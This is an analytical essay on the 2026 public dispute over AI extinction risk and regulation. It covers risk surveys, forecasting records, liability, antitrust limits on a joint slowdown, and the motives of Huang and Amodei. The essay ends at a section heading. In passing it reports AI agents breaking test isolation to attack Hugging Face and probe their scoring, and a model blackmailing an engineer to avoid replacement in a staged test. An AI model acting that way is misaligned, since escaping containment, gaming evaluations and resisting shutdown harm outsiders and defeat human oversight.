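| Audience at a Harvard event, published 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | Mean 50.5% |
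| 241 AI models, November 2026 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | None | Median 10% |

The Harvard figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the 2023 question for people attending a talk about the danger. Their average answer before the talk was three times that of the AI researchers. The organisers attribute the gap partly to who chose to attend, and also to changes in the wording and AI's progress since the 2023 survey. Self-selection may also skew surveys of AI researchers, though less, if people who care about the question are more likely to answer it.

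Kauk's own study, the most recent of these, put the 2023 question to AI models from 33 developers. The models agreed with one another much more than the researchers had, with the middle 90% answering between 3.5% and 15.8%. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures. These results shouldn't be counted as further support for Hinton, because the models learned from what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks they were probably repeating published estimates, not judging independently.

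"Superforecasters" are people with excellent records at predicting ordinary political and economic events. In a tournament whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, their estimates of existential risk were roughly a tenth of those given by specialists in the subject. This gives some support to Huang's side. But superforecasters built their records on many questions that resolved within months or a few years, so they could learn from their errors, and no one has had that kind of practice predicting extinction.

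People also handle very small probabilities badly. The same institute found that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when it asked for a percentage, but about one in 15 million when it asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Neither number should count as a settled belief, since the form of the question can change the answer by a factor of 750,000.

Individuals' estimates vary just as widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for the same line of research, and Bengio's estimate is 20%. These three know the technology about as well as anyone, yet their estimates differ by a factor of more than 1,000. They have read the same papers, so the gap must come mostly from what they assume about future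 systems and how people will respond to them.

People inside the AI companies have given some of the highest figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from September 2026. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a deadline in the cited remark. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's estimate is one of the few that conflict directly with Huang's, because the three years end in 2029. It is also far higher than what most surveyed researchers believe.

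### Zero needs evidence too

Huang is right that none of these estimates is scientific in the way an insurer's estimate of car crashes is. An insurer has data on millions of past journeys, but there are no past cases of superintelligent AI. Averaging 1,321 guesses shows what informed people believe but does not measure the risk. Knowing what they believe can help a government decide how much caution to take, though they could all be wrong in the same direction.

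The same shortage of data counts against 0%. Nobody has yet built the dangerous kind of system, so the absence of past AI catastrophes is evidence only about weaker ones. To justify exactly zero, Huang would have to rule out every route to disaster, including those nobody has thought of. Under the ordinary rules of probability, someone who starts at zero can also never raise the estimate, whatever the evidence, because updating multiplies the starting figure and zero times anything is zero.

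He may have meant 0% loosely, as "so unlikely that nobody should plan around it". That claim is much easier to defend, mainly because of the deadline. For everyone to be dead by the end of 2030, somebody would have to build a system far more capable than today's, it would have to turn against people or fall into the wrong hands, defenders would have to fail, and it would have to reach billions of people across the planet, all in a little over four years. AI also still depends on people to run power stations and make chips, so a system trying to keep itself running would have reason not to kill them yet. Huang did not make this argument in the answers reporters quoted, but it is stronger than his charge that his opponents are unscientific.

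It is not conclusive. Hinton told the BBC that the possible routes to catastrophe range from cyberattacks to a lethal virus designed by AI, and a person could use AI to make such a virus without the AI wanting anything. Still, most people who worry about extinction think the danger grows as AI becomes more capable, which implies less risk in the next four years than later.

The 2030 deadline also makes the two men's numbers less contradictory than they look. Hinton told "Newsnight" that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less. If he means a 10% chance spread evenly over the next ten years, the risk is about 1% a year, or roughly 4% by the end of 2030. If the risk rises over time, the share by then is smaller. Someone could therefore hold Hinton's view and think that Huang will very probably be right about 2030. That person would still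 disagree with Huang about 2036, for which Huang gave CBS no figure.

### What it would prove if 2030 passed safely

A short calculation shows that the world's survival to 2031 would be only weak evidence for Huang's view, though many people would say he was right.

Suppose you trust two forecasters equally, at 50% each. One puts the chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030 at 0%, and the other puts it at 10%. If no catastrophe has happened by then, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a probability of 1, and the second 0.9. By Bayes' rule, your trust in the first rises from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9), or about 53%.

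Surviving is only weak evidence for a forecaster who said 0% over one who said 10%, because the second also gave survival a 90% chance. If you trusted both equally at the start and the second had instead given the more realistic figure of 4% by 2030, surviving until then would raise your trust in the first to only 51%. To be 95% confident in the first, you would have to survive 28 periods in a row, each of which the second had given a 10% chance of catastrophe.

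Survival would be stronger evidence about the extreme estimates. If you started with equal trust in a forecaster who said zero and one who said 70%, survival would raise your trust in the first from 50% to 77%. But Williams's 70% was conditional, and it will not have been tested if governments regulate AI or the companies slow down in the meantime.

A catastrophe would prove the 0% forecast wrong, but there might be no survivors to learn from it. Hinton made a related point to the Guardian, saying that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance". To judge which forecaster to trust, people therefore have to look at predictions about smaller, earlier events, so Huang's charge about the track record is worth checking.

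### How good is the forecasters' track record?

Hinton's advice about radiologists was a bad forecast, and Huang is entitled to bring it up. But it concerned how soon AI would replace one profession, and it does not show that every prediction Hinton has made was wrong. In Dina's account, Huang names no other failed prediction, such as one of extinction by a date that has since passed.

Some of Hinton's warnings have held up better. In October 2023 he predicted that AI would learn to manipulate people so that they would not switch it off, as Hogg (2023) reported in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*. By July 2025, according to Digital Watch, he was citing models that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. He probably had in mind tests that Anthropic published that spring, in which it gave its model Claude a made-up story about being replaced and compromising emails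 about the engineer responsible. The tests partly confirm his prediction, since the behaviour appeared, but in a scenario that researchers built to provoke it. Hinton told the Guardian that a few years ago people also dismissed the idea of rogue agents talking to one another as science fiction, "and it's all happened", which is a fair description of the Hugging Face break-in.

Hinton has also repeatedly changed his timetable, which is another forecasting error. If he now expects the danger within a decade, then his earlier estimate of 30 to 50 years was far too long by his own current view. Huang complains that people like Hinton exaggerate, but here Hinton seems to have underestimated how soon the danger would come.

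Amodei has made a forecast that is easier to check. In March 2025, he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He was right about the direction, at a time when many programmers found the idea absurd. But AI was not writing 90% of all code by September 2025, or essentially all of it by March 2026. Anthropic reported in a securities filing, covered by Infobae in October 2026, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. So the evidence that AI has reached 90% comes a year after the first deadline, from a company that makes AI for writing code and has every reason to use it heavily. The filing does not show when Anthropic passed 90%, so it may have done so earlier.

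Either side can pick single forecasts that suit it, so a better check is a set of questions that many people answered in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers one such set, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. These forecasters are a good group for testing Huang's charge because three-quarters of them put more than a 10% chance on "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, from AI that can do every job better and more cheaply than people.

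| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
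| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

This is a passable record. The forecasters were almost exactly right about mathematics and AI research tasks, but they overestimated progress in software repair and underestimated hacking ability and revenue. They most overestimated how worried the public would become. Scores were as low as 2% on FrontierMath when they made their forecasts, so predicting little change would have been far less accurate.

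They also forecast how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They gave a 60% chance that it would raise its rating for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and it raised both. They gave only a 30% chance for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised that rating too. Events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten, so this result alone doesn't show the forecast was wrong. But Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters had underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise make such weapons, and it mentions a study in which superforecasters and biology experts also drastically underestimated this kind of help. That weakens the case for trusting superforecasters over people who are more worried about AI, at least on this subject.

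Epoch AI found that the worried forecasters predicted test scores well but effects in the wider world less well. Any argument that AI could cause extinction has to go beyond what AI can do in a test to what happens when people use it, defend against it and pass laws about it, and the forecasters' record on such effects is mixed. They were also mostly junior people recruited through a newsletter and social media, so their results aren't evidence that Hinton's or Amodei's forecasts are reliable. On the evidence of 2025, Huang would do better to accept their forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do and dispute their conclusions about what would follow.

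## Does AI safety need new laws, or engineering and the laws that exist?

On Tuesday 15 September 2026, Huang and Amodei gave different answers on whether AI safety needs new laws. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, interviewed both men in the keynote of Dreamforce, the company's annual conference in San Francisco. Amodei had called for a slowdown three days before the keynote, and Huang's CBS interview aired five days after it.

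### The Dreamforce keynote

Amodei spoke first, and when Benioff asked him about the state of the industry and pacing, he compared AI companies to carmakers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. He described a carmaker that believes it has the best safety record when a competitor has a safety incident, perhaps with its brakes. "Let's look at our own record," he advised, as quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026). He said the company should assume that it isn't perfect either, improve its practices, be more open and spend more on safety, and then organise the rest of the industry to set standards.

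The carmaker with the bad brakes presumably stood for OpenAI. Amodei had made the same point in his September essay, where he asked every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. A company can do most of this alone, without a new law, but agreeing on standards with competitors raises legal problems.

When Huang appeared later in the keynote, he told Benioff, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations." He treated safety as part of building a product that works. He said a company that isn't confident in what it has built shouldn't release it, and called this "a very obvious thing to do". He also thought companies already had a reason to behave this way, saying, "The market forces are already there" (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*). He probably meant that customers avoid products that fail, so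 a careless company loses business.

Finally, Huang denied that developers have to choose between safety and speed. 凤凰网 reports him saying that a company can control its pace until it is confident that the market will accept its product. He advised developers to "run as fast as you can" but to pause whenever they felt the technology was not in control. He was conceding that safety sometimes requires slowing down, but his point was that a company can decide when to do so without a government forcing it to.

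Like Huang, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that safety should mainly be the companies' responsibility. Benioff told ABC7 San Francisco that "we already have regulations around the models", though Stanciuc reports that he also wanted the companies to be accountable for the pace they set.

Amodei is less hostile to the argument about markets than the keynote suggested. In his November essay, he compared his "Race to the Top" to Adam Smith's invisible hand and called its effects very strong, but he also thinks competition pushes companies to hurry. Karpf, who is more pessimistic, thinks a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors are likely to produce the worst outcomes. He also points out that regulation shapes what a market rewards.

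Sellers lose customers over a fault most reliably when the buyer notices it, is harmed by it and can switch to another seller. All three conditions are likely to hold when a coding agent deletes a customer's files, but much less likely to hold when the harm falls on someone who never bought the product.

### Trump's phone call

Huang's view of regulation was also close to the president's. Trump phoned Huang at the All-In Summit on 14 September, the day before Dreamforce, and they talked on speakerphone in front of the audience for about five minutes, 凤凰网 reports. Trump attacked AI regulation and called talk of the risks a "hoax". Huang told him, "you saw through all of that", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*.

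A longer version of that headline says Huang agreed that AI doomsayers are "perpetrating a hoax", which is more than the quoted remark supports. 凤凰网 reports only that the two men agreed recent warnings of an existential threat were exaggerated. This milder account fits better with the CBS interview, in which Huang called concerns about AI safety legitimate.

Huang's argument at Dreamforce assumes that the risks are real and that companies will fix them. If the risks were a hoax, neither engineers nor lawmakers would have anything to fix. Huang and Trump therefore wanted the same policy for different reasons, and Huang's reason depends on how well companies manage the risks when nobody makes them.

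### Harm before release

The Hugging Face break-in is the best test so far of Huang's advice. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. The break-in may not have been an isolated failure. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) mentions news of an earlier cyberattack by a swarm of OpenAI agents.

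Huang's first rule, "Don't release it," does not cover harm done during a test. He later gave Klein a stricter one, that companies unable to contain their experiments should shut their labs. That rule applies to such harm only if the company notices that it has lost control. OpenAI presumably believed it had contained the agents, or it would have run the test differently. A company that is wrong about its safeguards can therefore follow the stricter rule in good faith and still have an accident.

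Market forces were also weak here. Hugging Face was not the customer for these agents, so it could not punish OpenAI by taking its business elsewhere. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality, and it is a standard reason to expect companies to spend too little on prevention. The break-in embarrassed OpenAI and may have made its customers warier, but this market pressure was indirect and came after the event.

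In Huang's favour, the break-in did little damage. Engineers in many industries learn a lot from small failures, and this one exposed faults that OpenAI could correct. If AI accidents stay small enough to learn from, companies may be able to keep correcting themselves. But Amodei fears that a stronger swarm could do enormous damage the first time it escapes. Much of the disagreement about new laws is about whether the industry will get enough small warnings before a serious accident, and whether companies will act on them.

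### What existing law can do

Huang has a better reply than market forces, because AI companies already answer to the courts. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported that month. The state is trying to use existing laws to hold the company responsible for harm done during a test. If it wins, Huang will have a strong example, and other companies will have a new reason to isolate their agents properly.

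Holding companies liable has advantages over detailed regulation. Lawmakers don't have to predict which fault will cause the next accident, and the company, which knows its systems best, can choose how to prevent it. Liability also protects outsiders, whom the market protects badly. As the victim, Hugging Face could presumably bring a claim of its own. That decision would now concern Huang directly, because Nvidia bought Hugging Face for $13 billion in September, according to 凤凰网.

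The main weakness is that courts usually act after the harm. California sued about four months after the break-in, which is quick for a lawsuit but slow for an industry whose capabilities change within months. A company also cannot pay more than it has, so if a swarm did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as Amodei fears, the victims might recover only part of it. After an extinction, there would be no court to hear a case. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a company less reason to prevent the largest harms than their size would justify.

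Courts also need a standard for what counts as an adequate safeguard. A statute could set one in advance; otherwise judges have to work it out case by case from expert testimony. New safety rules could therefore make existing liability easier to enforce. A loss for California would be evidence against Huang's position, at least if the court found that OpenAI had no legal duty to contain its agents during a test.

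Huang's earlier lobbying complicates his reliance on existing law. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reports that he had opposed separate AI rules in each state, and that at least 30 states had bills on matters such as disclosure, bias and safety. His concern is reasonable, since a company might have to meet dozens of different standards. Trump backed a single national standard that would override state rules. But that standard would itself be a new law, and a weak one could leave states with fewer laws to enforce.

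### Why a joint slowdown might be illegal

Amodei also wants the government to relax an existing law for certain purposes. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why an agreement to slow down might violate it.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. An agreement to limit output is a classic example, because companies that jointly produce less can usually charge more. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to develop and release better models more slowly, a court might see that as limiting output, whatever their reasons.

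A safety defence may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association had banned its members from bidding against one another on price and argued that price competition endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition gives better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. Their lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

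The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. He compares several versions of the scheme and raises the possibility of a law.

| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
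|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | More defensible than a formal agreement, but still similar to a joint restraint |
| The companies formally agree to pause together | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Congress requires developers to stop at set thresholds | Largely disappears, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

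Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a joint pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

Huang's advice at Dreamforce belongs in the first row of the table. A company that pauses alone breaks no competition law, so in his view nobody needs a waiver. Felstead replies that a lone pause would achieve little because another company would take the lead. Whether a waiver is necessary therefore depends on whether one company can achieve enough by pausing alone.

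### What Amodei asked for, and who objected

Before September, Anthropic had raised the possibility of a joint pause. In an essay quoted by Felstead, Anthropic's research institute said the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Without requesting an exemption from antitrust law, Anthropic had also urged regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the current law permits.

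In his September essay, Amodei went further and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver". Ingham reports that Amodei thought the government had to issue the waiver for certain kinds of safety conversation, but that officials did not have to take part in the companies' discussions. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei also said government mediation would help.

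Huang told Klein that it made no sense for companies doing such complex work to seek relief from antitrust or product liability law. According to 凤凰网, which carried Reuters' report of the interview, he added that anyone who asks for regulation shouldn't ask to be exempt from existing regulation. But a company can consistently want a new safety rule and think that an old rule, written for another purpose, gets in the way of safety. Huang's objection is stronger for product liability, because an exemption would remove one of the main reasons for a company to be careful, and it is hard to see why a slowdown would require one.

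Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, which builds language models for businesses and governments, objected more strongly. He told The Times that the plan was "a cartel by any other name" and that it would let the largest companies dictate terms to everyone else. As the head of a smaller competitor, Gomez has an interest in saying so, but his company is also the kind a cartel would hurt, because companies at the frontier could set standards that only they could afford to meet. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they still wanted a way to hold safety talks.

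Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, wrote in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That supports Huang's view that existing law is enough, at least for sharing safety research or testing methods. An agreed limit on the speed of development is a harder case because it comes much closer to limiting output. In *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) doubted that the companies could form a cartel at all, because technology executives are so competitive and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not want to join one. This should reassure Gomez a little, but it is bad news for Amodei, because a slowdown that Meta ignored would give Meta time to catch up.

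On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports and, Stan notes, contains no leaked documents. It alleges that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

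The consumers' complaint relies on three statements. Amodei wrote that some conversations would need a waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint treats Amodei's request as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and their decision to proceed as a sign of intent. These are only allegations, and companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. But the case shows why a company's lawyers might advise against even discussing the pace of AI development.

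By the end of November, OpenAI therefore faced one lawsuit accusing it of agreeing to slow down and another accusing it of taking too little care. It could lose either, both or neither, because a company can improve its own safeguards without making a deal with competitors. Existing law gives companies little guidance on how far they may cooperate on safety. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and Felstead thinks new guidance from them would help. State attorneys general would still be free to sue.

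### Were the companies asking for fewer laws?

Huang told CBS that the companies warning about AI were not asking for more laws and wanted relief from existing ones. The first claim is wrong about Anthropic. In the essay where he asked for the waiver, Amodei also called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment to let in outside evaluators. In June he had asked for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

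By July all three of the leading developers had proposed some new form of oversight, and Axios compared each proposal to an existing body:

- Amodei wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release from the start.
- Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wanted something like FINRA, the body that US brokers fund to regulate themselves under federal supervision. Its reviews would begin as voluntary and might later become a condition of selling models.
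- Altman wanted something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a forum led by the US that would certify countries and companies.

The second part of Huang's charge is partly right, since an antitrust waiver is relief from an existing law. Some evidence also suggests that companies wanted more relief than Amodei described. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means making it harder for competitors to catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials said that AI companies had asked for relief from liability, though 凤凰网 notes that they did not name the companies. Neither report shows that Anthropic was one of them, but if it was, it asked for more in private than Amodei did in public.

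A new law could remove much of the need for a waiver. If Congress told every frontier developer to slow down at a certain point, the companies would not have to agree among themselves, and elected officials would set the terms instead of the largest AI companies, including Anthropic. That would meet much of Gomez's objection, and someone who dislikes the waiver because it favours large companies might prefer legislation. Amodei moved in this direction in November, when he proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Huang rejected both the waiver and legislation at Dreamforce and with Klein, which leaves each company to slow down alone.

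There are also fair reasons to be wary of legislation. Critics have long accused Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its own position, and small companies may find compliance harder than large ones do. Laws also take time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He is urging lawmakers to move faster, but their slowness also supports Huang's position, because a rule written slowly for today's models may fit the next ones badly.

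### Huang in June and in September

Three months before Dreamforce, Huang had sounded more favourable to regulation. He told the Associated Press in Texas on 16 June that there was a need for some government regulation and safety standards for AI. This is a paraphrase by Boak (2026) in *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*, so the wording may not be Huang's. Speaking about export controls, Huang said officials had to be "very specific about the risk" before they set a policy.

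Both statements can be true if Huang meant in June that the US needs the regulation it already has. His interview with Klein suggests another explanation, that he distinguishes laws on AI development in general from rules for particular products. He told Klein he was not against new rules for products such as self-driving cars. If existing rules had gaps, he said, the federal road safety agency should step in, and he would certainly add more regulation. Taken literally, his Dreamforce remark, "We don't need any new laws," contradicts this, but he was probably talking about laws on AI development in general, since he was answering Amodei's call for a slowdown.

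The politics had also changed by September. In June the Trump administration was intervening more in AI. It had just put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and Trump had signed an order for voluntary government screening of new models before release. By Dreamforce, Trump was calling the risks a hoax, and the White House Accord later that month relied on voluntary commitments. Huang may have changed his emphasis because the president did, or he may have been answering a different question.

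Huang's favourite comparison does little to help the case against new laws. He told the Associated Press that people once portrayed cars as killers of children, and that society adapted by building sidewalks and crosswalks and learning to keep children out of the street. Carmakers' engineers made none of those changes, and crosswalks protect people partly because the law requires drivers to stop at them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no equivalent of a road safety agency. As Felstead notes, Anthropic has acknowledged that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy. By the standard Huang applied to cars, that looks like a gap, unless cases such as California's show that the courts can fill it.

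## Do Huang and Amodei have ulterior motives?

Huang and Amodei both stand to make money if the public and the government accept their views of AI, but there is fair evidence that each believes what he says. When Huang told CBS that people who warn of the end of the world must have "ulterior reasons", he was repeating an accusation he had made in several forms for more than a year.

### "Only they should do it"

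Huang and Amodei's public quarrel began on 11 June 2025 at VivaTech, a technology trade show in Paris. Asked about one of Amodei's forecasts, Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*).

Huang said Amodei believed AI was "so scary that only they should do it", so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone would lose their jobs, "which explains why they should be the only company building it". "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe," Huang said, arguing that safety came from working in the open.

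An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI, and that he had asked for a national transparency standard, which would apply to Anthropic too.

Amodei has denied that he thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the whole industry. "That's the most outrageous lie I've ever heard," he said on the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology podcast on 30 July 2025, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025). The technology site Wccftech also quotes him as saying, "I've never said anything like that."

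Amodei seems to be right on the narrow point. Neither Nolan nor Lichtenberg cites him saying that only Anthropic should build AI, and his published reason for founding the company assumes that others will build it anyway. Huang presented his own inference as Amodei's belief. But the claim that Amodei called a lie also goes further than what Huang said in Paris, where he did not mention controlling the industry.

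Huang's inference had some basis. Amodei told Kantrowitz that he had left OpenAI to found Anthropic partly because he doubted the sincerity of rival companies, and that anyone who works for a dishonest leader is "just contributing to something bad". Someone who believes that will naturally want his own company to lead. Competitors therefore have some reason to be suspicious of the rules he proposes, though wanting to lead is different from wanting to be the only AI company. Amodei's remarks also show that he judges his rivals by their motives, much as Huang does.

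In the same interview, Amodei said it made him very angry when people called him a "doomer" who "wants to slow things down". Less than fourteen months later, he asked the industry to slow down. He has said that AI itself changed in the meantime, which is a good enough reason if AI has accelerated as he says. He also told Kantrowitz that progress matters to him personally because his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within the next three or four years. By that logic, a slowdown that delayed medical research would cost lives, so Amodei has at least one strong motive for opposing what he now proposes.

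### Startups, product launches and "doom marketing"

Huang's accusation in January 2026 was about regulation. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang wants the AI doom and gloom to stop* reports that he complained on the No Priors podcast that "very well-respected people" had painted a "doomer narrative", and asked why they were talking to governments "to create regulations to suffocate startups". He named nobody, but Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s CEO Says You Shouldn’t Talk Bad About AI*, thinks he meant Amodei, and reports that he called such people "deeply conflicted". But Huang is also a chief executive who talks to governments about AI rules, and he had lobbied against separate rules in each American state, so any conflict of interest that disqualifies Amodei would disqualify Huang too.

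Apart from the question of motives, Huang argued that people had wanted to slow the industry down two years earlier, and that by moving fast it had made AI better at reasoning and at grounding its answers in facts. "The end has not come," he said, adding that the first part of a product's safety is that it works as advertised. This is a good argument about errors, since a more capable model usually makes fewer of them, but it is weaker when applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were dangerous partly because they were good at hacking.

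By June critics were accusing Amodei of "doom marketing". Warning that a product might be catastrophic also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which could attract customers and investors. Amodei told Bloomberg's Emily Chang that he wanted to "push back hard" on the accusation, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). He said that he talks in every interview about ways to address the risks, including tax policy, and blamed three-second clips on social media for making his warnings look like a stunt. He said his message was that "no doom is coming" but that people should see the problem ahead of time.

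That answers the charge that he only spreads fear, but it does not show that the warnings are bad for sales. The article appeared on 11 June, the day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, so a critic could link it to the launch. But Amodei had been giving warnings all year and Anthropic releases models often, so some warnings were bound to fall close to a launch.

In September, Huang himself linked talk of hacking to product launches, telling the Goldman Sachs conference that such talk was a way to create demand, Bomey reported. That could explain why companies were talking about hacking that week, but not the July break-in. Companies can profit from real threats too, so Huang would still need to show that this one was smaller than people were saying.

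### What Nvidia gains

Huang has a commercial interest in AI's continued growth, since it lets Nvidia sell more chips. Nvidia also benefits when many companies build AI, because a very large customer can bargain over the price or design its own chips, as Google and Amazon have done, while a startup mostly has to buy what is available. Rules that "suffocate startups" would therefore hurt Nvidia by hurting its customers. Nvidia would also like to sell more chips to China.

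Anthropic's history shows why Nvidia might not want one company to win. Its early employees wrote software that lets Claude run well on several kinds of chip, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic冲刺万亿估值IPO，英伟达拟投百亿美元与芯片巨头深度绑定* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times report. Google and Amazon invested billions in Anthropic while Nvidia held back, and Anthropic grew more interested in their chips. Other chief executives have described pleading with Huang for supplies, but Anthropic did not have to. Huang has since said that not investing earlier was his mistake.

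Google now owns 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon owns 14.6%, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Both compete with Nvidia in chips, and both would benefit if Anthropic came to dominate the market. Nvidia would benefit too, because it sells chips to Anthropic and to companies that supply Anthropic's computing power, such as SpaceX. But it would probably do better with a dozen strong developers that all relied on its products.

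It is harder to say how much a slowdown would cost Nvidia. Companies might buy fewer chips to train larger models, but they would still need chips to serve existing customers and test the models they had built. Huang told Ezra Klein that the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. Investors have put enormous sums into data centres because they expect rapid growth, so their loss of confidence might hurt Nvidia more than the slowdown itself.

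### The dispute over open-weight models

The two companies' interests conflict most directly over open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. Huang champions these models, while Amodei argues that they are prone to misuse because nobody can monitor or control them. Olson (2026), in *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*, calls the commercial reasons for these positions "clear". Nvidia could sell chips to many of Anthropic's rivals, and Amodei has to persuade customers that Claude is worth paying much more for than a cheap open-weight model.

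Each side also has a serious safety argument. Claude runs on computers that Anthropic operates or rents, so the company can look for misuse, close an account, or correct a fault for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do any of this once other people have copied it, and users can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. On the other hand, outside researchers can study an open-weight model directly, without the developer's permission, and may find faults that the developer missed or preferred not to publish.

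Nvidia made this argument to Fortune in August 2025, saying that thousands of startups and developers were improving safety. It accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", meaning that he wanted rules that would favor established companies. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei had called open source a "red herring" on the Big Technology podcast because large language models are opaque. A programmer can read ordinary source code to learn what a program does, but nobody can do that with a model's parameters.

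Amodei is right about this difference, but it only partly answers Huang. Researchers can still learn a lot by running experiments on parameters they cannot read, and outsiders know even less about a model whose parameters are secret. By September 2026 Amodei had accepted some of Huang's complaint about the "dark room", since his embedded evaluators would let a few trusted people inspect a model without letting everyone copy it. That does much less for a startup that wants a cheap model of its own, or for Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to that startup.

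Nvidia also increased its stake in open-weight AI that month by agreeing to buy Hugging Face, the main place to share such models. Owning it would give Nvidia an obvious reason to oppose restrictions on those models, though Huang may have favoured openness for other reasons all along.

### Nvidia's $10 billion investment in Anthropic

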